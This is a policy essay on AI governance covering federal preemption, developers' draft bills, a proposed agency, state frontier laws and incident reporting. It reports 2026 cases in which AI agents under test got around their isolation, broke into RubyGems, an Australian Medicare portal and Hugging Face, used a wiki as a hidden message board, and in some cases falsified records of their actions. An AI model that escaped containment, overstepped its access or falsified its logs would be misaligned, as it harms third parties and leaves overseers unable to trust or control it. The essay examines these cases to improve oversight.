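Supporters of a single preemptive law have a democratic argument as well as an economic one. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer argues that the idea of states as laboratories breaks down when one or two large states impose their rules on the whole country. If a developer applies California's rule everywhere, Texans live under a law their own legislators did not write, whereas Congress is the only legislature that voters in both states elect.

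The economic argument is that companies serving all fifty states need one set of definitions and duties. Schruers argues that inconsistent rules fall hardest on small businesses, and that some may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* criticises Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework for ignoring the patchwork of state laws, though it welcomes her reliance on flexible standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Cato's Juan Londono (2026) argues that a modest bill addressing the core concerns has the best chance of becoming law, because any bill must survive a veto by a president who favours light regulation.

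CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue from assumed faster adoption of AI. Because the estimate is mostly a forecast about adoption and covers state AI laws generally, it is poor evidence about the frontier laws, which affect a few companies that spend billions and hardly affect small businesses. Schruers's point about conflicting definitions is sound for the many state laws on chatbots, hiring and children's safety, but the frontier bills leave most of those laws in force.

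Thierer's argument is harder to answer because it applies even when the state rule is good. Floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum that states may exceed, doesn't resolve the problem, since a strict state could still set the national rule. But ceiling preemption, which bars stricter state rules, lets Congress remove a state's protection and put little in its place. The ten-year freeze on state AI laws that the House proposed in 2025 would have done this, and the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1.

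### The developers' own proposals

The developers also want national rules and have drafted their own proposals. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for the democratic governance of AI. It would require an assessment of each frontier model before release, rely on private assessors and keep developers liable for severe harm, with no blanket exemption. One strength of the plan is that its parts support each other. The assessment is meant to find dangers before release, independent assessors check the developer's account, and liability gives developers a reason to take both seriously.

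In a marked-up copy of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) finds weaknesses in all three. The requirement can bind developers only to the extent that the federal testing centre has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The plan assumes an industry of private assessors that does not yet exist, although with roughly five frontier laboratories the government could do the work itself, perhaps faster and more independently. Liability would give the other duties force, but the blueprint states it only as a principle, which still has to be turned into a legal standard.

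A government tester is more practical than it may sound. If five laboratories each released four frontier models a year, and each review took ten specialists a month, the work would require about 17 full-time specialists. At the $1 million a year that Thomas thinks a good AI engineer costs, the June draft's $100 million would pay for far more of them. The current limit on civil service pay is a bigger obstacle than the budget.

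Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers under the bill would test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Outside evaluators would have to warn the Commerce Department of an imminent danger within 72 hours. But the department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend it. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports.

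In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the company's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. That criticism is fair on emergency power, because the July FRONTIER bill lets an official act first and answer to a judge afterwards. But the company's draft is stronger on whistleblowers, whom the July bill does not protect.

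The L.A. Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) doubts the industry's motives more broadly, because its leaders welcome regulation they have designed and Sam Altman still asks for a "lighter touch". These motives do not settle whether a proposal is good, but they give lawmakers a reason to look most closely at the parts that would benefit a developer, such as preemption and a high threshold for halting a model.

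### A new agency instead of patches

Ramzanali and Lenhart think even a good frontier statute would be incomplete. They compare the government's habits to "technical debt", a programmer's term for quick fixes that make later changes harder. Congress never wrote suitable rules for the data brokers, cloud services, search engines or app stores that AI depends on, so officials now stretch old laws to cover AI. The agency Ramzanali and Lenhart propose would cover competition and data, enforce safety testing and transparency, and have staff in place for the next technology.

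Events in 2026 support their complaint about improvised rules. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. The government lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Bullock takes no side on whether the order was justified, but objects that officials relied on powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no proper process. The export controls took effect quickly, and a new agency might be slower, but neither the company nor the public could tell what standard the model had failed.

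Bullock also argues that if AI becomes a serious national security problem within a few years, only the federal government will have the resources to respond, and it cannot build a skilled staff in a few months. An agency that starts with modest duties could build that staff before it needs stronger powers.

It is less clear whether the agency should cover data and competition from the beginning. Testers don't need a ruling on app stores to judge whether a model helps someone make a weapon, so safety testing could start first and the rest could follow. Ramzanali and Lenhart would reply that this is how the debt built up. Their case is stronger for competition and data, which affect each other because the same few firms control both. The earlier objections about lobbying and presidential control would also apply to a single agency.

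### Experiments in the states

Fiefia defends the states as "laboratories of democracy" that have acted because Congress has not. Fiefia's bill, HB 286, would have made large developers in Utah publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. It cleared a state House committee without opposition but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and plans to bring the bill back.

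Fiefia would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This follows Ostrom's principle of matching each authority to the area a problem affects. It would also leave much of the regulation of frontier AI to the federal government, which fits poorly with HB 286 unless states act only until Congress does.

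The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a common standard does not require preemption. Its director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections in federal law. Companies would then have little reason to complain about differences between laws, and courts could settle any direct conflict under the usual rule that federal law prevails. Butler also says the president cannot erase state laws by executive order. A December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to sue states and withheld some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws.

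Legal pressure can end a state's experiment before anyone learns from it, as happened in Colorado. The company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements.

The state frontier laws have also been disappointing as experiments because the three are nearly identical, so they test only one combination of instruments. Researchers might still learn whether an audit adds anything by comparing developers' conduct before and after 2028, but the same firms will be adjusting to every other rule at the same time.

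The states' advantage is speed. California passed more AI safety laws in the autumn of 2026, and its outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, has recommended much more. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes proposals for emergency shutdown orders, continuous independent evaluation and kill switches that a company's own AI systems could not disable. The state could also cap the computing power that a developer uses for AI research done by AI. Xavier Becerra, the incoming governor, has promised to follow through.

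Wiblin argues that California can act sooner than Congress because its governor and legislature broadly agree, while supporters of a federal law do not yet have the votes to override a veto. Developers also could not move all their researchers out of the state within months, and the law can reach companies that do business there. In the five-firm game, these limits on leaving are strong enough for a strict rule to hold. A court challenge is a greater risk than developers leaving. The legislature returns on 7 December. The proposals would go well beyond the template California shares with New York and Illinois.

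## What the incidents of 2026 showed about separate checks

California's proposals follow a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. Most of the agents were being tested by their developers, and outsiders often learned of the break-ins weeks or months later. Most of the published cases involve OpenAI, but Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports similar ones at Meta and at Google, whose Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a safety test in May. Three of OpenAI's cases are documented well enough to show who knew, whom the company told and which rules applied.

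### RubyGems, May

RubyGems is a site where programmers share packages of Ruby code. On 11 May 2026 a swarm of agents began flooding it with packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The site refused new accounts for four days from 12 May, and its staff removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. The staff could not tell who was behind the attack.

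Outsiders linked the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents four months later. The Nightingale Collective, a nonprofit research group with no access to OpenAI's records, had just studied a German programming wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the group connected the two cases because hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and both sets of agents had opened 49 of the same files.

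When the group published its findings on 11 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet, for what it called benign tasks. RubyGems found no evidence that the attempts to steal credentials had succeeded, according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. People in the RubyGems community told the researchers that OpenAI had never informed them of its role.

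No rule clearly required OpenAI to report the incident. Nobody was hurt, so the American state laws did not apply. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the EU's AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two explanations for the lack of disclosure. Either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the other cases had come to light, or it knew and did not tell RubyGems. A duty to search for incidents would address the first problem, and a penalty for concealment would address the second. A reporting deadline alone does little about either, because it starts only when a company knows of an incident, and an authority can notice a missing report only if it learns of the incident some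 other way.

### The Medicare portal, June

Services Australia, a government agency, publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, through an online portal. In June an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the public models, was researching medical spending as part of a test. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian institute, it got past the portal's restrictions, read public and non-public files and wrote a small file to the server. Neither the company nor the government has found that the agent saw personal information.

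In November a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct most of the following timeline, in Australian dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past runs |
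| 1 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meets Australia's deputy prime minister and does not mention it |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox that takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff open the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the mailbox |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and tell the national cyber agency |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the cybersecurity coordinator know by now |
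| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has told the public |

Mynavi News reports the meeting on 1 September, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports the warning to the cyber agency.

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to email the Australian government, which took 9 more to pass the news on. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap before its email to validating and investigating the facts. A three-day deadline like New York's, starting when the company recorded the breach, would have saved 26 days. It would not have shortened the 54 days in which neither OpenAI nor Services Australia had noticed the breach.

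In any case, no such deadline clearly applied. Australia has no dedicated AI safety law, although the government plans to introduce one in 2027. Its computer crime law prohibits intrusions, and a taskforce is examining whether OpenAI broke it. According to the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research group, an American prosecutor would face difficult questions about a company's intent when its agent, rather than an employee, breaks into a system.

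The company also used a channel meant for outsiders who discover weaknesses, although its own agent had already exploited this weakness. Staff at Services Australia spent days confirming the weakness before alerting the rest of the government. Later, officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

### Hugging Face, July

In July, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. About 1,200 agents got around these controls, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. Some also falsified the records of what they had done. If a monitor, an auditor and an incident report all relied on those records, they would fail together, which is called a common-cause failure.

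OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It told the European Commission before telling the public, Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports. Anthropic did the same with its own incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into real organisations during tests because a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet.

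Commission officials described these briefings as voluntary. The briefings came before the Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August, so they are weak evidence that the EU's legal duty works. The companies may have given them because they expected to need the Commission's goodwill.

Answers came more slowly in the United States. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI after the breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. Meanwhile, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, the Commission had received an incident report on the wiki, which the public learned about only when Reuters investigated. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had applied such pressure.

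### An EU duty that depends on a definition

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch examine that duty in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026). An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

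- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software that controls a machine, and did not adapt it when they added the rules on general-purpose models. Harm to property is the only part that plausibly fits the Hugging Face breach, and property here seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI did not have to report the breach.

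The Commission reads the reporting duty more broadly. Its guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, and the code of practice that OpenAI signed covers cases in which the model is the attacker. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the code's deadlines as five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. Bastians and Herbosch think that courts should accept the broader reading because the duty exists so that regulators learn about dangers they cannot see. Until a court rejects the literal reading, a company could still use it to defend not reporting an incident.

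It is unclear how far the Act covers models still in testing, and this matters here too because an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the Hugging Face attack. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, and that a report then had to cover the internal model too. If only unreleased models had taken part, the duty to report would have been much less certain.

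A separate duty covers high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* describes the draft guidance on it. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* objects that the draft assumes one system, one failure and one cause. That assumption would fit a faulty exam-scoring program better than 700 agents working together.

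Bastians and Herbosch suggest that the AI Office confirm that reportable incidents include attacks by a model and near misses that reveal a materially greater danger. They would extend reporting to models used only internally that have a substantial impact in the EU, though they are unsure that the Act allows it. They also consider protecting companies from sanctions for incidents they report, as aviation does. This would encourage disclosure, but full protection would weaken the incentive to prevent incidents. Tinbergen's rule implies that a separate, heavier penalty for concealment would encourage disclosure without weakening that incentive.

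California faces a similar choice. An executive order directs state officials to recommend a new definition that covers losses of control like the Hugging Face breach. LawAI recommends listing observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model's escape from its controls, so that developers need not judge how much the risk has grown. It also recommends requiring reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, the only one of these remedies aimed at the 54 days in the Medicare case.

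California's existing law limits both which incidents officials hear about and what they can do with a report. A developer has to give little more than a date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. The emergency services office that receives the report cannot order a technical investigation or warn other developers with the same weakness. LawAI proposes giving the office both powers and requiring developers to keep evidence for five years.

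### Plans for prevention but not for joint response

Even a prompt report has limited use if nobody has decided what to do with it. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers' published policies plan for prevention but not for a joint response when prevention fails. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, and they name the people who decide within each company. They do not settle what a developer, a cloud provider and a government will each do if a model copies itself out of a laboratory, or if a cyberattack disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory.

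Mengesha notes one rule that does make a company's conduct depend on its rivals'. Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without similar safeguards. The rule is transparent and conditional, as a coordinated response would need to be, but it relaxes precautions instead of strengthening them.

According to Mengesha, the gap exists because a firm that slows development or keeps emergency staff on standby bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Firms also prefer vague plans because exact ones limit their freedom to bargain with regulators and rivals. And they do not know how others will respond. In experiments on climate change, groups had to invest enough to stay below a dangerous threshold, and cooperation collapsed when players did not know where that threshold was.

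Mengesha's remedies come from public health, nuclear safety and the protection of infrastructure:

- **Commitments made in advance.** Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report certain threats within a set time.
- **Shared protocols.** The international scale for nuclear events gives every country the same vocabulary for an accident's severity.
- **Standing venues.** American agencies responsible for critical sectors keep permanent channels open with the companies that run them.

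In the Medicare case, a commitment could have set a date for telling the affected government. A shared protocol could have marked OpenAI's email as notice of an intrusion rather than a tip about a weakness, and a standing contact could have passed it to a duty officer. Together, these measures might have removed most of the 38 days between the discovery and word reaching the prime minister's office.

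To put the remedies into practice, Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans saying what they would do in each. One developer might promise to suspend its own tests within a day if a rival's agents defeated a kind of isolation that the first developer also used. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and run exercises. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing resources, and a company that failed to act as promised could forfeit a deposit.

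Mengesha acknowledges that the registry could fail too. Companies might file plans they could not carry out, officials might mistake a full registry for readiness, and the industry might persuade the panel to leave out awkward scenarios. OpenAI had signed the EU code and still filed no formal report on RubyGems, which casts doubt on Mengesha's suggestion that transparency may be enough without a legal commitment. A plan also takes effect only once somebody notices the incident, so a registry would not have shortened the 54 days.

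Mengesha's registry could begin without a global agreement, in one country, between two governments or within a group of laboratories, as long as their procedures could later fit together. This approach, called polycentric governance, needs much less agreement than a treaty would.

### Evaluators inside and outside the company

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. They had access to internal records and published an account of how the agents had worked together. But OpenAI set the terms of the review, which covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after that week. The researchers had only a few days in the company's offices.

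David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups like METR must weigh the risk of losing access when deciding how hard to push. A bank examiner has less reason to worry about this, because the law gives the examiner the right to enter. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford thought OpenAI's terms had made a truly independent investigation impossible.

Access has since broadened. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, under which it can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. These arrangements address the complaint about a few days on site, but they are still voluntary contracts.

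A METR review published on 20 October shows what reviewers can learn from access to unpublished evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

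The Nightingale Collective, by contrast, had no access and did not depend on OpenAI's goodwill, and it traced two incidents that the company had not made public. Its work would score almost zero on a measure like Mehta's, which multiplies a tester's independence by its access. Such a measure suits model testing, but it understates how useful people with different kinds of evidence are for finding incidents.

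### Investigators with different powers

American authorities responded to the incidents with their existing powers. California's attorney general and a group of attorneys general from Republican-led states each opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI разкри нова атака на своя ИИ*. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy.

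An FTC subpoena can compel an answer, which the letter from Ryan and Casar could not. But the FTC investigates whether a company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. If OpenAI had promised users that it contained its agents securely, the breach might make that promise deceptive, but without such a promise the breach would be harder to bring under the law. The subpoena power is therefore useful for checking public claims, but much less useful for deciding whether a test was safe to run.

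These inquiries overlap most on the incident that OpenAI had already disclosed. No government body investigated the RubyGems incident over the summer, because none knew of OpenAI's role. Several investigators may still find different things in the same documents, and the model of capture suggests that a company would have a harder time influencing all of them. But the four inquiries into the disclosed breach do not make up for the lack of any into RubyGems at the time.

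| Check | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's review of its past runs | The Medicare breach, after 54 days | Possibly RubyGems, which OpenAI did not disclose |
| Researchers without access | OpenAI's role at RubyGems and on the German wiki | Anything that left no public trace |
| METR and Redwood review | How the agents cooperated against Hugging Face | Events outside roughly one week |
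| Reports to the EU | Hugging Face and the German wiki | RubyGems |
| American state reporting laws | None of the three | All three |

Federal action against Anthropic was unrelated to these break-ins. The June export-control order against Fable 5 came a month after the RubyGems attack and a week before the Medicare breach. Export rules govern who may obtain a model, and they do little about an agent that attacks other organisations from inside its own developer's laboratory, where the summer's incidents began. Officials used these rules against Anthropic without knowing what another developer's agents were doing.

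The Defense Department had already acted against the same company for a nearly opposite reason. In March it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the removal of the company's products within 180 days, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A federal appeals court upheld that decision two to one, reasoning that "manipulating" a product need not involve bad intent. A federal court in California had found that a parallel decision under another law was retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

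The two orders rest on different laws but conflict in their effect on developers. In March the government penalised a company for limiting what customers could do with its model, and in June it limited who could have the model. A developer's own restrictions are one check on misuse, so the March order weakened that check while other officials were asking for more checks. A single authority would have had to weigh the two aims against each other, although a president who controlled it could have decided either way.

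### What one authority would have changed

A single AI authority with the power to demand documents could have put Ryan and Casar's question to OpenAI and required an answer. In Australia, one office with a duty officer could have received the email directly, without it passing through a public mailbox and several agencies. Such bodies could help a government pass on information and act on it, but it could get most of that benefit by naming one recipient for reports and leaving its other agencies in place.

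It is harder to see how a single authority would have found the incidents sooner. OpenAI did not know about the Medicare breach until August, so it could not have reported it to anyone in June. If the authority had used California's definition of an incident, it would not have heard about any of the three cases. If it had relied on the agents' own records, the falsified ones could have misled it, as they might have misled the company.

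An office that received complaints from victims could have helped by comparing them. RubyGems was attacked in May, and the wiki's moderators were deleting the agents' pages in June, but each saw only half of the pattern. With both complaints, the office might have noticed that the same files kept appearing, as the Nightingale Collective did in September. That could have led investigators to OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. But the AI laws in force put the reporting duty on developers, not on the organisations that their agents attack, so neither victim had an obvious place to complain.

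### Why published incidents are a biased sample

The public knows about these cases because someone found and published them. A company that searches its logs harder and publishes what it finds will therefore look less safe. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents, and one finds and publishes 80% of them while the other finds and publishes 10%. The public would see 16 incidents from the first and 2 from the second, so the more careful developer would look eight times as dangerous. OpenAI may top the list because of worse containment, a larger review of past runs, the "oai" labels its agents left behind, or some combination of these.

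The sample also favours incidents with visible victims. RubyGems is a public site whose managers announced the attack, and the wiki kept a public history of its edits. A break-in at a private firm might leave no evidence for outsiders to study, and the firm might not want customers to hear of it. Developers in countries without reporting duties or an inquisitive press have less reason to disclose incidents.

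Independent searches for incidents could help estimate how many have been missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose a developer's own review finds ten incidents, outside researchers find six, and three appear on both lists. The developer has found half of the outsiders' incidents, so it has probably found about half of all incidents. That implies a total of about 20. Thirteen are known, so both searches missed about seven. If both groups tend to find the same conspicuous cases, the true total is higher. If an authority replaced both searches with one of its own, it could no longer use this method to estimate what it had missed.

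The record also leaves out checks that worked, because when an evaluator persuades a developer to fix its containment before a test, no incident follows and nobody publishes a timeline. The three cases therefore make the existing checks look worse than they are, though nobody can say by how much. The incidents also caused little documented lasting damage, so they are weak evidence of how the same authorities would handle an agent that did serious harm before its developer noticed.
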